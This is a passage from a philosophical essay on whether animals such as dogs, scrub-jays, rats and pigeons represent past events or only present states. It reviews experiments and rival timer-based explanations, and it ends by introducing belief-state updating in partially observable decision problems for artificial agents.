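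Evans thought there could still be a fact about which description was correct. The speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, each with its own cause, or she might have one underlying state for each word, so that the same state helps her understand all ten sentences with the name *a*. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, explains that on this view a satisfactory theory has to reflect the causal structure of the speaker's physical states, presumably those of her brain.

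The two possibilities lead to different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker with 100 separate dispositions has to learn each sentence individually. If she instead has a state for each word, and can tell what each word contributes to the meaning, she could in principle learn only ten sentences that together use each name and each predicate once, and understand the other ninety without having heard them.

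If brain damage destroys the state for the name *a*, the speaker will stop understanding the ten sentences that contain the name but still understand the other ninety. If the speaker instead had 100 separate dispositions and lost ten at random, the chance of losing exactly the ten for sentences that share some word would be about one in 870 billion. But real damage isn't random. The brain might keep the dispositions for similar sentences close together, so one injury could destroy them all. Learning and loss together are therefore better evidence than loss alone.

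Evans didn't apply his test to animals, but an observer could apply it to the dog by changing one of the supposed beliefs and seeing what else changes. Suppose the dog has buried ten bones in ten places. If it has a separate belief about each burial and one shared belief that buried bones stay put, then forgetting one burial should affect its behaviour at one place, while learning that buried bones soon disappear should affect its behaviour at all ten. If the dog has only ten present-tensed states that share nothing, it should have to learn about each place separately.

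But a dog might lose interest in all ten places because it wants bones less, or because disappointment at one place makes it less willing to dig anywhere. A better test would teach the dog something that should change its expectations by different amounts at different places, depending on what happened at each one.

Evans didn't think his test identified beliefs. He held that the states underlying a speaker's understanding of words aren't beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, feed it to an enemy or take a little of it to get out of an obligation, while a rat that became ill after eating it may only avoid it. If the dog passed the test, we would know it had two states, but we would still have to find out what else it could do with them. The test also depends on beliefs being inner states and not only patterns in behaviour.

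### A rule learned after the burial

A numerical example shows how a lesson could affect two places differently. The dog is certain that it buried bone A three days ago. It gives a probability of 0.81 to having buried a bone at B one day ago, because it was dark and the thing may have been a stick. It also believes that a buried bone has a 0.9 probability of staying put each day. Dogs presumably don't do this arithmetic, but the numbers make it easy to see what information each explanation needs.

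The probability that a bone is still there is the probability that the dog buried it, multiplied by the daily rate once for each day since. With a rate of 0.9, the probability is the same for both bones. Suppose the dog then learns that the rate was 0.5 all along.

| | Bone A | Bone B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the dog buried a bone | 1 | 0.81 |
| Days since | 3 | 1 |
| Still there, at 0.9 a day | 1 × 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
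| Still there, at 0.5 a day | 1 × 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 |

A dog with separate records of the two burials can apply the new rate to each, and should now look for bone B, which is more than three times as likely as bone A to still be there. A dog that has kept only its present estimate for each place has 0.729 for both, and no rule using only those numbers can give different answers for A and B. It may become less confident about both bones, but it has no reason to prefer either.

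Smith's strategy of drawing every conclusion at the burial doesn't help here. The dog could have worked out in advance how likely each bone was to be there on any later day, but only at the old rate. To be ready for any rate it might learn about later, it would have had to keep the information about the burial in some form.

The dog has to learn that bones have been disappearing faster than it thought since before the burials. If it learned only that they would disappear faster from now on, both estimates would fall to about 0.365 by tomorrow, whether or not it had kept separate records. To make clear that the faster rate applied to past days, an experimenter could, for example, let the dog find that most of the bones it had buried elsewhere over the same few days were gone.

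The experimenter would also need to know that the dogs had no preference between A and B before the lesson, and to vary which place was which. Each dog should make only one choice, because a dog that tried both places several times could learn which to prefer. If 20 dogs each chose once and were only guessing, there would be about a 2% chance that 15 or more chose B. A result like that would be good evidence that the dogs had kept more than a present estimate.

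### When a state becomes a record of the past

Someone who prefers the undercutting explanation can reply that the dog did keep something more, but that this too was present-tensed. Suppose that each burial starts a timer, and that the dog has the current reading of the timer as well as its estimate. It has "0.729, three ticks" for bone A and "0.729, one tick" for bone B. To correct an estimate, it multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 once for each tick:

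A: 0.729 × (0.5/0.9)³ = 0.125

B: 0.729 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.405

These answers are right, and the dog reached them without using any stored information about how sure it was when the bones were buried. Even a cruder state about the present might be enough. The dog could represent A as an old bone and B as a new one, and then learn that old bones are mostly gone.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts that there are two states. The dog now has a timer reading for each bone and a separate rule that it can revise. Changing the rule affects both bones, while changing a reading affects only one, so Evans's test counts them separately, and joint manifestation is no longer a reason to doubt that result. The remaining disagreement is about content, specifically whether three ticks on a timer represent that something happened three days ago.

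An animal that tracks elapsed time needn't be thinking about the past. Hoerl quotes the psychologist Teresa McCormack, who compares an animal's timer to a stopwatch. A person can look at a stopwatch and work out when it started, but an animal could respond to the reading without working that out. Hoerl also cites Christopher Peacocke, who thinks that sensitivity to elapsed time is important to understanding the past tense, but that having a mechanism with this sensitivity doesn't amount to thinking about time.

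A thought can be about something that has existed for a long time without being about an earlier time. A dog could represent a bone as old by representing its present condition, such as being dry and crumbly, so the fact that the bone has a past doesn't show that the dog has a thought about the past. Bennett once made a similar mistake about the thought "I think". He recalls in his 1986 preface that he had argued that this thought uses the concept of oneself, that a self stretches back into the past, and that anyone who has the thought must therefore be able to make judgments about the past. He later saw that a thought about a self with a past need not be about an earlier time.

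One sign that the dog has a record of the past would be that it keeps information that no longer describes anything present. Hoerl describes an animal that only updates its model of the world and discards old information once it stops being relevant to what the animal does or expects. Suppose the dog watches a neighbour take the bone from under the bush. If it is an animal of this kind, it should lose the state that represented a bone there. If it later learned that this neighbour always puts bones back where he found them, and then returned to the bush, it would have kept information that had seemed to have no further use.

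Scientific American describes an experiment in which jays had to find a cup containing food by using visual details they had no reason to think important when they first saw them. They chose correctly 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two cups, and less often with more. The psychologist Jonathon Crystal, who was not involved in the work, thinks a bird can succeed only by retrieving the episode and finding the information it now needs.

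This is good evidence that jays store more than they need at the time, but it doesn't show that they store information about the past. The cup still has its colour and pattern, so a jay could represent food as being in a cup with a certain pattern, and use the pattern when it became helpful, without thinking about when it saw the food. The case of the returning neighbour is a slightly better test, because the bone under the bush is gone. A determined defender could still suggest that the dog had kept a present-tense state representing the bush as a place for bones.

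A record that the dog used to put events in order would be harder to replace. Suppose the dog has buried a bone in each of four flower beds and has also seen a gardener turn over the soil in each bed. The digging meant nothing to the dog at the time. On Friday, in another garden, it learns that gardeners take away any bones they dig up.

| Bed | First event | Second event | Bone on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
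| 1 | Gardener digs on Sunday | Dog buries bone on Monday | Still there |
| 2 | Dog buries bone on Tuesday | Gardener digs on Wednesday | Gone |
| 3 | Dog buries bone on Monday | Gardener digs on Tuesday | Gone |
| 4 | Gardener digs on Wednesday | Dog buries bone on Thursday | Still there |

A dog that works out what happened should choose bed 1 over bed 2, and bed 4 over bed 3. Neither a preference for newer bones nor a tendency to avoid beds where the gardener has dug recently would produce both choices. The preference would lead the dog to choose bed 2 over bed 1, and the tendency would lead it to choose bed 3 over bed 4.

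The dog could still use a shortcut if it represented each bed only by the last thing that happened there. To prevent this, the experimenter could let a cat sleep in all four beds on Thursday night, so that the last event was the same in each. The dog might instead have a timer for every event and compare the readings. If it uses this comparison, without any training, to work out which event came second and so whether the bone is still there, it is doing what Hoerl and McCormack call temporal reasoning, and an explanation that calls the readings present-tensed no longer attributes any less to the dog.

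### Scrub-jays that learned how fast food decays

Nicola Clayton, K. S. Yu and Anthony Dickinson published the nearest real experiment in 2003. They worked with western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. The jays' searches were already known to depend on how long ago they had stored a perishable food. In a 2001 study by the same researchers, jays that had cached crickets quickly learned to search for them after one day, when the crickets were still fresh, and to avoid them after four days, when they had rotted.

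In the 2003 experiments, the jays extended these preferences to delays between one and four days. After the jays had cached crickets, but before they could recover them, the researchers gave the birds new information about how fast crickets decay. The jays reversed their preferences when they searched. According to Discover, they abandoned caches whose contents were past their expiration date. Clayton and her colleagues concluded that jays can combine information about caching with information they acquire later.

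Jays have a practical reason to keep the two beliefs separate. They live in California's Central Valley, where temperatures range from below 10°C to over 40°C, so cached insects rot at very different rates. If a jay estimated a cricket's shelf life when caching it and remembered only that estimate, it would often be wrong after the weather changed.

This experiment rules out the simplest undercutting explanation, which is that caching a cricket puts a jay into a state that represents good food in that place and expires after a time set at the start. If that were right, new information about other crickets would make no difference to the state, and the jay would keep searching until the original time ran out.

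A slightly richer explanation still fits the results. Caching starts a timer in the jay, which has learned to connect some readings of the timer with fresh crickets and others with rotten ones. When it finds that crickets have rotted sooner than expected, it comes to connect an earlier reading with rotten crickets. When the timer for its own cache later reaches that reading, the jay searches elsewhere. It never has to think about the day when it cached anything. This explanation also fits the jays' success at intermediate delays, since a jay could respond to a reading between two familiar ones without reasoning about rates of decay.

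Hoerl says that such explanations work only for regularities the animal has already encountered. The jays had encountered the new rate of decay, although only after caching the food they applied it to. So a timer and a revisable connection could explain their behaviour, provided they had seen crickets rot at about the age their own crickets had reached when they searched. Their behaviour would be harder to explain this way if they had to work out the condition of crickets at one age from what they had seen at a very different age.

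Another possibility is that finding rotten crickets made the jays dislike crickets in general. An experimenter could check this with a cache so recent that its crickets would still be fresh even at the faster rate of decay. A jay that now disliked crickets would avoid this cache too, while a jay that took their age into account would search it. If the jays search it, the reversal is good evidence that they have one state for each cache and a separate, revisable state for how crickets decay, but weak evidence that either state is about the past.

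The reversal also doesn't require the jay to distinguish between two caches it had valued equally, as the dog must with bones A and B. An experimenter could add this requirement by using an old cache the jay is sure of and a recent one it is less sure of, and checking that it searches both equally often before it gets the new information.

Teaching jays that crickets last longer than they thought would provide another test. If jays learn instead that crickets decay faster, they need only give up a state that they still have. But suppose a jay has already stopped searching for some crickets because it takes them to be rotten, and then learns that crickets last much longer. If its timer had deleted the state, the jay would have no reason to go back to that particular place. Hoerl allows that a timer may sometimes suppress part of an animal's model for a while instead of removing it, which could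 explain the jay's return. But the observer would then have to accept that the jay had kept information about a cache it no longer had any use for.

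## Applying the test to animals that remember what, where and when

Food-storing birds are better subjects for a parsimony test than a dog with a bone. They hide several kinds of food in many places, and some kinds rot sooner than others, so an observer can test whether a bird's search depends on how long ago it hid the food. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) reported that scrub jays' searches do, in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, and many later experiments on animals' memory for events build on this work.

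### Jays and rotten worms

Scrub-jays prefer wax worms (wax moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms, unlike peanuts, rot. Clayton and Dickinson first let a group of jays learn this by caching both foods and recovering them either 4 hours later, when the worms were still fresh, or 124 hours later, when they had gone bad.

In the main trials, a jay cached either worms or peanuts in one half of a sand-filled tray while a clear cover blocked the other half. It cached the other food in the other half 120 hours later, and 4 hours after that it could search the whole tray. On some trials the worms had been cached for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124, and on others the reverse was true. Each jay had one trial of each kind with food in the tray, and then one test of each kind. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand before the jays searched, so the jays couldn't see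 or smell where the food had been.

With two more groups, the experimenters swapped one group's old worms for fresh ones and took the other group's old worms away, as a thief would.

| What the jays had found after 124 hours | First search on worm side, worms 4 hours old | First search on worm side, worms 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten worms | 80% | 0% |
| Fresh worms | 100% | 100% |
| No worms | 100% | 71% |

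The groups are small. In the top row, 80% means four birds out of five. If those five jays had chosen at random, all five would have started on the peanut side in the 124-hour test about 3% of the time.

The jays that always found fresh worms control for forgetting. If jays forget where they stored worms faster than where they stored peanuts, this group should also have switched to the peanuts after 124 hours. It did not switch, although it searched the worm side less than after 4 hours.

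The top row also fits a simpler rule, which is to go to the side where the jay cached most recently. That side was correct in both tests, so these jays could have chosen it without knowing how long ago they had cached anything. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, reports that later experiments ruled out this sort of reliance on how familiar each place was.

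*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat the original result with more controls, using data from 2013 and 2014. With only two places to search, a jay that avoids one will end up in the other whether or not it expects food there, so the researchers used four trays. The jays cached worms in one and pine nuts in another, and couldn't get into the remaining two until the test. A jay that had merely lost track of its worms after the longer delay, here 76 hours, should spread its searches over all four.

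Only four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. After 76 hours, one started with the pine nuts, one with the worms and two with trays they had never used. Another four jays completed only the 76-hour test. Of the eight jays that completed it, three started with the pine nuts, two with the worms and three with unused trays, which is close to what random choice would produce.

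Over the full 20 minutes, the jays searched most in the worm tray after the short delay and most in the pine-nut tray after the long one, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The effect was clearer when Worsfold and colleagues counted only pokes, in which a jay pushes its beak straight down into one spot, and left out broad sweeps across the surface. The jays directed more pokes at the worm tray after the short delay (p = 0.008).

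Worsfold and colleagues think their results add confidence in the earlier findings. The study is decent evidence that jays know where their worms are after 4 hours, but weak evidence that they switch to the other food once the worms are old, which is the part that depends on time. No group in the study always found fresh worms, so forgetting could still explain a switch.

### What "episodic-like memory" means

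The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, memory for events one has experienced, from semantic memory, memory for facts. He first defined episodic memory by its content, as information about dated events and how they are related in time and space. He later added that the person must consciously relive the event. Clayton and Dickinson saw no obvious way to test a bird for conscious reliving, so they called their jays' memory "episodic-like".

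*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists the criteria that researchers use for episodic-like memory. The animal has to recall what happened, where and when. It has to hold these together as a single memory and store them in a way that doesn't fix in advance how it will use them. An animal can meet one criterion and fail another. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) describes pigeons that learned to report what a stimulus was, where it had been and how long ago it had appeared. When the experimenters asked about two of these features in a row, the pigeons' answers didn't fit a single combined memory.

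Episodic memory differs from past-directed belief. Zentall gives the example of the signing of the Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776. He knows about it, and so has a belief about the past, but he can't remember it. Conversely, an animal might have a vivid image of a worm in the sand without representing the worm as something from an earlier time. So a parsimony test has to determine whether jays represent that they cached worms some time ago, or only what Tulving, in a passage Hoerl quotes, calls "what kind of food is where, and what state it is in". It can leave aside whether they relive anything.

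### Explaining the jays with an interval timer

In the past-directed reading, a jay in the 124-hour test believes that it cached worms on the left about five days ago and has a general belief that worms don't last that long. Teresa McCormack proposed in 2001 that an interval timer would be enough to explain where the jay searches, much as a timer could explain the searches for crickets. In training, the jay learns to search the worm side at one timer reading and avoid it at another. In the test, the current timer reading determines where it searches.

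Training gave the jays all the experience this explanation requires, because they had already dug up worms after exactly 4 hours and exactly 124 hours, and the tests used the same two delays.

Hoerl describes an even simpler role for the timer, which amounts to adding a time limit to Smith's undercutting explanation. The timer only determines how long the jay goes on representing worms in that place. After that, it no longer occurs to the jay to look there.

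De Kort and colleagues took up McCormack's challenge in 2005 and, according to Worsfold and colleagues, found that jays could learn about food that ripens as accurately as about food that rots. The paper *Why might animals remember?* cites the same work as evidence that jays can learn to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one.

This result rules out an expiry date as the whole explanation. A representation that can only lapse would make a jay less likely to search as time passes, but these jays became more likely to search. McCormack's own version can still explain the result, because a jay can learn to connect a late reading of a timer with good food as easily as an early one. She proposed that version four years before the result, so she did not add the learned connection to accommodate it.

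The hummingbirds that Pan and Carruthers cite against Hoerl and McCormack are a similar case. A drained flower is empty at first and full later, so Hoerl and McCormack's explanation again needs a timer with learned readings. A partly refilled flower might distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a hummingbird drains a new kind of flower, returns after 5 minutes and finds it a third full. It drains the flower again and next returns after 15 minutes, an interval at which it has never found this kind of flower full. A bird that knew how fast the nectar was coming back could work out that interval. A bird with only a timer could choose it only if it had learned something suitable from other flowers, which an experimenter could prevent by raising the bird in captivity.

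A more practical worry about timers is that a jay would need so many of them. Jays and nutcrackers store food in a very large number of places, and one clock can't give the age of every cache. But a bird doesn't need thousands of clocks if its memories change with age in a regular way. *Remembering the "when"* describes tests of simulated memory systems of this kind on about 20,000 caching events, with three kinds of food and 1,000 places.

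### Simulated jays

In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built such a system into a complete simulated bird and compared its behaviour with that of real birds. Clayton had also run the original jay experiment.

When their simulated bird caches a worm in a tray, connections grow between the units that respond to the tray and a unit that stands for worms. Over the following nights these connections move through a series of layers. When the bird sees the tray again, the worm unit becomes active in whichever layer the memory has reached, so the age of the cache determines which layer is active. Each layer has its own connection to searching, and finding a rotten worm weakens the active layer's connection.

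The model reproduces the reversal in jays that learned, after caching crickets, that crickets rot sooner than the jays had expected. The simulated birds cache crickets in a different tray on each of three days and get each tray back three days later. Finding rotten crickets in the first two trays weakens the connection from the layer that holds three-day-old memories. The memory of the third tray has reached that layer by the time the tray comes back, so the birds search less for those crickets. The simulated birds do not need to work out the condition of crickets at an unfamiliar age, because all the crickets are three days old when the birds can search for them.

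In one of the planning experiments, jays cached worms in tray A, and for half of the birds the experimenters moved the worms to tray B before the birds could search. Those birds later preferred to cache in B. The simulated bird develops the same preference without thinking ahead. When it searches tray A and finds nothing, the sight of the tray reactivates its memory of what it cached there, and the failed search weakens the connection that led it to cache there the day before.

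Brea and colleagues compared this model with one in which the bird plans by "mental time travel", thinking back to past events and ahead to future ones. In the second model, the bird stores the sequence of its past experiences. Before caching, it finds earlier occasions that resemble the present one and replays what happened next. Across 28 experiments (11 on memory, 11 on planning, five on hunger for particular foods and one control), the model without mental time travel did at least as well. Removing its memory component made it much worse at the memory experiments, so the birds seem to need some record of how old their caches are.

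When the simulations used as many birds as the real experiments, they reproduced the results of the most important statistical tests only 48–55% of the time. With ten times as many birds, they did so 85–90% of the time. If the model is right about real jays, many of the original experiments used too few birds to be likely to get the results they reported, and some of those results depended on luck or on researchers publishing mainly their successes. Alternatively, real jays may behave more consistently than simulated ones. That possibility doesn't favour mental time travel, because the model that included it did no better.

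The model's fit to the 28 experiments is also less impressive than it sounds, because Brea and colleagues adjusted its parameters separately for each one. When they used one set of parameters for all of them, the model couldn't capture how much the results varied between experiments. They suggest that the season or other unobserved conditions may have caused this variation.

So mental time travel isn't necessary to explain these results, but that doesn't yet settle what the jays represent. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, point out that an associative model may be a rival to episodic memory, or it may describe how a brain carries out episodic remembering. The simulated bird has a memory of each cache, stored in a layer that depends on when the bird made the cache. But the bird only uses the layer to decide whether to search. It never works out which of two events came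 first or uses their order to reach a conclusion, so "three-day-old crickets here" describes its state as well as "I cached crickets here three days ago" does, and attributes less to it.

### Rats and the time of day

Knowing how long ago something happened is different from knowing when it happened. Someone may remember that a call came on Tuesday morning but have to count how many days ago that was. In 2008, William Roberts and colleagues tested which kind of information rats use. In their maze, the return of a favourite food depended on the time of day for some rats, on the time since their last visit for others, and on both for the rest. The rats learned to use the time since their last visit but not the time of day, and an interval timer is enough to explain this result.

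Wenyi Zhou and Jonathon Crystal reported a different result in 2009. In their experiment, which Zentall describes, a rat visited four arms of an eight-armed maze and found chocolate in one and ordinary food in the other three. Two minutes later it could enter all eight arms. The chocolate arm had new chocolate in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, and the rats went back to it more often in the morning.

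With a delay of only two minutes, a rat could do this by responding to the time of day at the test. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* explains how Zhou and Crystal addressed this by extending the delay to 7 hours. Rats that had found chocolate in the morning then took the test much later in the day, and the rats' choices still depended on the time of their first visit. For another group of rats, the chocolate came back in the afternoon instead. Zhou and Crystal also found evidence that the rats weren't measuring the time from when the lights came on to the test.

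These controls do not rule out that the rat drew its conclusion on the first visit. After training, a rat that finds chocolate in the morning can represent that arm as worth another visit, then remember this and forget the time. The *Toolbox* review raises a similar worry, that rats may store what they need because training has taught them to expect the test.

To test whether a rat remembers when it found food or only that the place is worth another visit, an experimenter could change the rule after the first visit. Suppose a rat finds chocolate in one arm of a maze in the morning, then learns in a second maze that chocolate now comes back only if it was found in the afternoon, not the morning. The rat will return to the arm if it remembered only that the arm was worth another visit, but should not if it remembered the time of its visit. Even a rat that remembered the time might just have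 attached "morning" to the arm as a label, as it might attach a smell. Its memory would then be richer than a timer reading, but would still not be a belief that something happened earlier.

### Ravens and the nearness of a reward

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath's 2017 study, in which ravens had to choose between food and a tool, has a similar problem. Hoerl and McCormack found that the ravens that didn't have to wait were also closer to the apparatus. A better design would vary the wait and the distance separately. Some ravens would pass the apparatus just before choosing and then wait 15 minutes to use the tool, while others would choose far away from the apparatus but use the tool as soon as they reached it. If only the wait affects their choices, distance isn't the explanation, although the ravens could still have learned the effect of waiting from earlier trials.

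### Questions an animal doesn't expect

All these animals could have learned during training which information they would need. Zentall thinks it would be better to ask an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. His example is asking people what they had for dinner last night. Most people have to think back to the meal, though someone who always has pizza on Mondays can answer without remembering it.

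An experimenter has to teach a pigeon a way to answer such a question before asking it. In one experiment Zentall describes, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just received food and a green one if they had not. Separately, they learned that food followed vertical lines but not horizontal ones. On occasional trials, the red and green lights then appeared unexpectedly after the lines. The pigeons chose correctly over 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

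The pigeons might have based their answers on the lines rather than on whether food had appeared, since food had always followed vertical lines. So on other trials, food followed the horizontal lines instead. A pigeon relying on the lines would have answered wrongly on these trials, but the pigeons were right over 80% of the time. Zentall thinks the surprise made the outcome more memorable.

Another experiment tested whether pigeons could remember where they had just pecked. The pigeons learned to choose one colour after pecking on the left and another after pecking on the right. Later, in a separate task, they had to choose between vertical and horizontal lines, and the side didn't matter. When the coloured lights appeared unexpectedly, the pigeons correctly reported the side they had pecked over 71% of the time.

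The past-directed reading is more appealing for the pigeons than for the jays because the pigeon's peck is over. Cached worms are still in the sand as far as the jay knows, so it can represent them without representing anything past. But a peck or a meal has lingering effects, and the pigeons chose within moments, when they may still have tasted food or been leaning to one side. Their early training could have taught them to peck red in response to these effects, without thinking about what had caused them.

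The experimenters partly guarded against this. Before the coloured lights appeared, the pigeon had to return to the centre to peck a shape. In a follow-up study, it had to make a central peck on ordinary trials too, so that the central light gave no warning of a question. The pigeons were still right over 62% of the time. That makes posture a less likely explanation, but an internal effect could persist after the pigeon moved to the centre.

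Zentall replies to a related objection, that these intervals are too short for episodic memory. Someone who can't find their keys may retrace their steps and remember a recent phone call that distracted them, and he sees no reason to deny that this is episodic memory. His reply is fair as a point about episodic memory, but it doesn't help with the parsimony test, where short intervals are a problem because the pigeon can respond to effects of the past event that are still present.

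Claudia Fugazza and colleagues used much longer intervals with dogs in 2016. They taught the dogs to copy a person's action on the command "Do it!", and then trained them to lie down after watching an action instead. Once the dogs expected to lie down, the experimenters unexpectedly gave the command a minute or an hour after the action. Fugazza and colleagues concluded that the dogs had remembered the action, because enough of them copied it.

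It is hard to believe that a dog held a posture for an hour. But a dog that has watched a person touch an umbrella could store a representation of touching the umbrella and retrieve it on command, without representing that anyone had touched the umbrella earlier. The surprise command shows only that the dog stored something it didn't expect to need. To test whether the dog represents the past, the experimenter could show it two actions and see whether it can copy the earlier one without having been trained to pick out earlier actions.

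Knowing some symbols doesn't remove the problem either. Zentall describes a chimpanzee who had learned to communicate with symbols and who saw someone put food outside the fence of her enclosure. When a different caretaker arrived later, she pointed to the symbol for the food and then toward the food. An up-to-date picture of her surroundings was enough for her to report where the food was. To report the past, she would have needed to say something like "someone put it there".

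### Rats that remember a list of smells

Zentall finds an experiment on the order of events most convincing. In 2024, Sheridan and colleagues gave rats lists of between 4 and 11 odours and trained them to choose the one that had come third from the end. Separately, the rats looked for food in a maze with no added smells. Then, on a single trial, four arms had distinctive odours for the first time. Afterwards the rats unexpectedly had to choose between the third odour from the end and one of the others. According to Zentall, all the rats chose correctly, and the result was essentially the same when the researchers added a 15-minute delay.

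A rat can't pass by always choosing the older smell or always choosing the newer one. If the odours are A, B, C and D, the right answer is B, which is newer than A but older than C and D. The rat might instead choose the smell whose memory has faded by the right amount, but this becomes very difficult after 15 minutes. If the odours came a minute apart, B would be 50% older than C when the rat chose straight away (3 minutes against 2), but only about 6% older after another 15 minutes (18 minutes against 17), and animals' timing errors generally grow with the length of the interval.

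Sheridan and colleagues take the result to show that the rats replayed the list in memory. The rats didn't know when a list would end, so it seems they could only find the third odour from the end by going back over the list afterwards. But a rat could also find it without replaying the list, by keeping the last three odours in three mental slots. Each new odour would go into the first slot and push the others along, and the oldest would drop out. Whenever the list stopped, the third odour from the end would be in the third slot.

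This is a very pure form of temporal updating. The rat would have three filled slots at every moment and wouldn't need to represent any odour as earlier than another. The training gave the rats good reason to develop such a system, and their success in the maze shows that if they have one, they also use it when they don't expect a question. But to show that they can think about the order of the odours, an experimenter would have to ask about something the slots don't contain, such as which odour came first in a list of eight.

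### How strong the rival explanations are

The table compares the two readings of each experiment, assuming that the results are sound.

| Experiment | Richer reading | Present-tensed rival | Does the design separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jays and rotting worms | I cached worms here five days ago | A timer reading that goes with bad worms | No |
| Jays and ripening food | I cached this long enough ago | A late timer reading that goes with good food | No, but it rules out a state that simply expires |
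| Hummingbirds and nectar | I drained this flower a while ago | A timer reading that goes with a full flower | No |
| Ravens and tools | I will get the reward later | The reward is near, or tools have been worth less after waits | No |
| Rats and morning chocolate | I found chocolate here in the morning | This arm is worth another visit | No, but it rules out the present time of day |
| Pigeons and recent food | I ate just now | An after-effect of eating, linked to red | No |
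| Dogs and copied actions | The person did that | A stored action that the command calls up | No |
| Rats and lists of smells | B came before C and D | B is in the third slot | No |

Boyle and Brown are less ready to favor the rival explanations. They say the evidence, including evidence from brains, appears to converge on the conclusion that many species have episodic memory. In chickadees, for example, researchers found patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, that each seem specific to one act of caching. The pattern occurs when the bird caches the food and again shortly before it retrieves it, but not when the bird merely visits the place. This is a reason to think the bird has a separate state for each caching event, but neural recordings don't directly settle whether that state is about the event or about the food left there.

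Hoerl and McCormack say that any explanation of the jays' behaviour must include some way of tracking elapsed time, and that this alone is enough to explain it. Boyle and Brown's main objection is that a temporal updating system has other components too, so it isn't clearly the simpler explanation. It also isn't clearly simpler if "simpler" means older in evolution, because episodic memory may be very old and widespread. Boyle and Brown add that temporal updating could in principle explain even sophisticated human behaviour, but that some of those explanations would be implausible.

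Given enough slots and timers, an observer could describe almost anyone as a creature that only updates, so a "no" in the table means that the richer reading is unproven, not that the rival is likely. Boyle and Brown also complain that many rivals are too vague to assess. That is a fair criticism of the stored-action explanation of the dogs, since nobody has said how such a state would form or how long it would last. It no longer applies to the timer explanation of the jays, which Brea and colleagues worked out in enough detail to run on a computer. Boyle and Brown conclude that researchers can't yet settle the question by experiment alone.

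Boyle argues in *Learning From the Past* that episodic memory is useful because it lets us learn something from an event after it is over. In her example, a driver doesn't notice on the way to work that construction has begun on a nearby freeway. When someone asks about the freeway later, he thinks back to the journey, realises that there was construction and decides to avoid the freeway. Boyle suggests an experiment to test whether animals can also learn something new from a past event by remembering it, since existing tasks only show whether they can retrieve what they had already learned.

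The jays that learned something new about crickets after caching them come close to this, but they needed only one new fact, about a kind of food they already had reason to track. A stricter version would use an event that seemed unimportant when the animal saw it, such as the gardener's digging in the four flower beds, and make its importance depend on whether it came before or after another event. A present-tensed state could store many details of the digging, but it would be much harder for such a state to record which event came first.

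### Recurring faults

Training that teaches the animal the answer is the hardest fault to avoid, because an animal without language has to learn the task somehow. Repeated rewards can also teach it a shortcut that has nothing to do with time. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards*, the apes learned to associate food with places. The best protection is to train animals on one set of delays, positions or foods, test them on another, and rely on the first test trial, as Sheridan and colleagues did.

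Cues that are present at the test are easier to deal with once somebody has noticed them. Experimenters can remove a cue, as Clayton and Dickinson did when they replaced the sand. Sometimes it is better to make the cue misleading, as with the pigeons that received food after the wrong lines. If an animal still answers correctly, it can't have been using the cue. Experimenters can't remove the time of day or the animal's own body, so they can only make those cues misleading.

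Once critics of richer readings have seen a result, they can nearly always find a timer, a label or a slot that would have produced it, and their explanation then gets credit for predicting something it was made to fit. People who favour richer readings make the same mistake when they take any success as a sign of memory for the past without having said what a jay with only a timer would have done. Both sides could state their predictions before the experiment. Brea and colleagues have made a start by using their two models to design an experiment in which simulated birds with and without mental time travel should behave differently. A moderate number of real jays should be enough to tell which model is closer.

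## Applying the test to artificial agents that act without language

An experimenter testing a jay has to guess what the bird learned before it arrived, and can't test the same bird with two different histories. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can record every observation it has ever received, copy it halfway through a trial, and give the two copies different information. The agents in this section control a robot or a character in a simulated world. Most of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward. Because they don't use language, an observer has to judge them by their behavior, as with the dog, or by examining their internal workings.

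### Acting on partial observations

Suppose a delivery robot puts a parcel in a locker and later has to decide whether to go back for it. Someone may have collected the parcel, and the robot can't see into the locker from the corridor. Researchers model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The world is in some state (here, whether the parcel is in the locker), actions can change the state, and the agent receives observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

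A belief state is a probability distribution over how the world is now, given everything the agent has observed and done. "Belief" is a technical term here, and using it doesn't settle whether the agent has beliefs in the sense that matters for the dog. If an agent with belief state b performs action a and then observes o, its new probability for a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

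T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o if the world is now in s′. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) presents the calculation as two steps, predicting how the state has changed and then correcting that prediction using the observation.

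For example, the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that the parcel is in the locker, and people collect a fifth of parcels each hour. After an hour the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The robot then sees that the locker's light is on, which happens 90% of the time when a locker is full and 20% when it is empty. The new probability is 0.72 × 0.9 ÷ (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2), or about 0.92. The robot needed its previous estimate and the new observation, but didn't need to know when or how the parcel got there.

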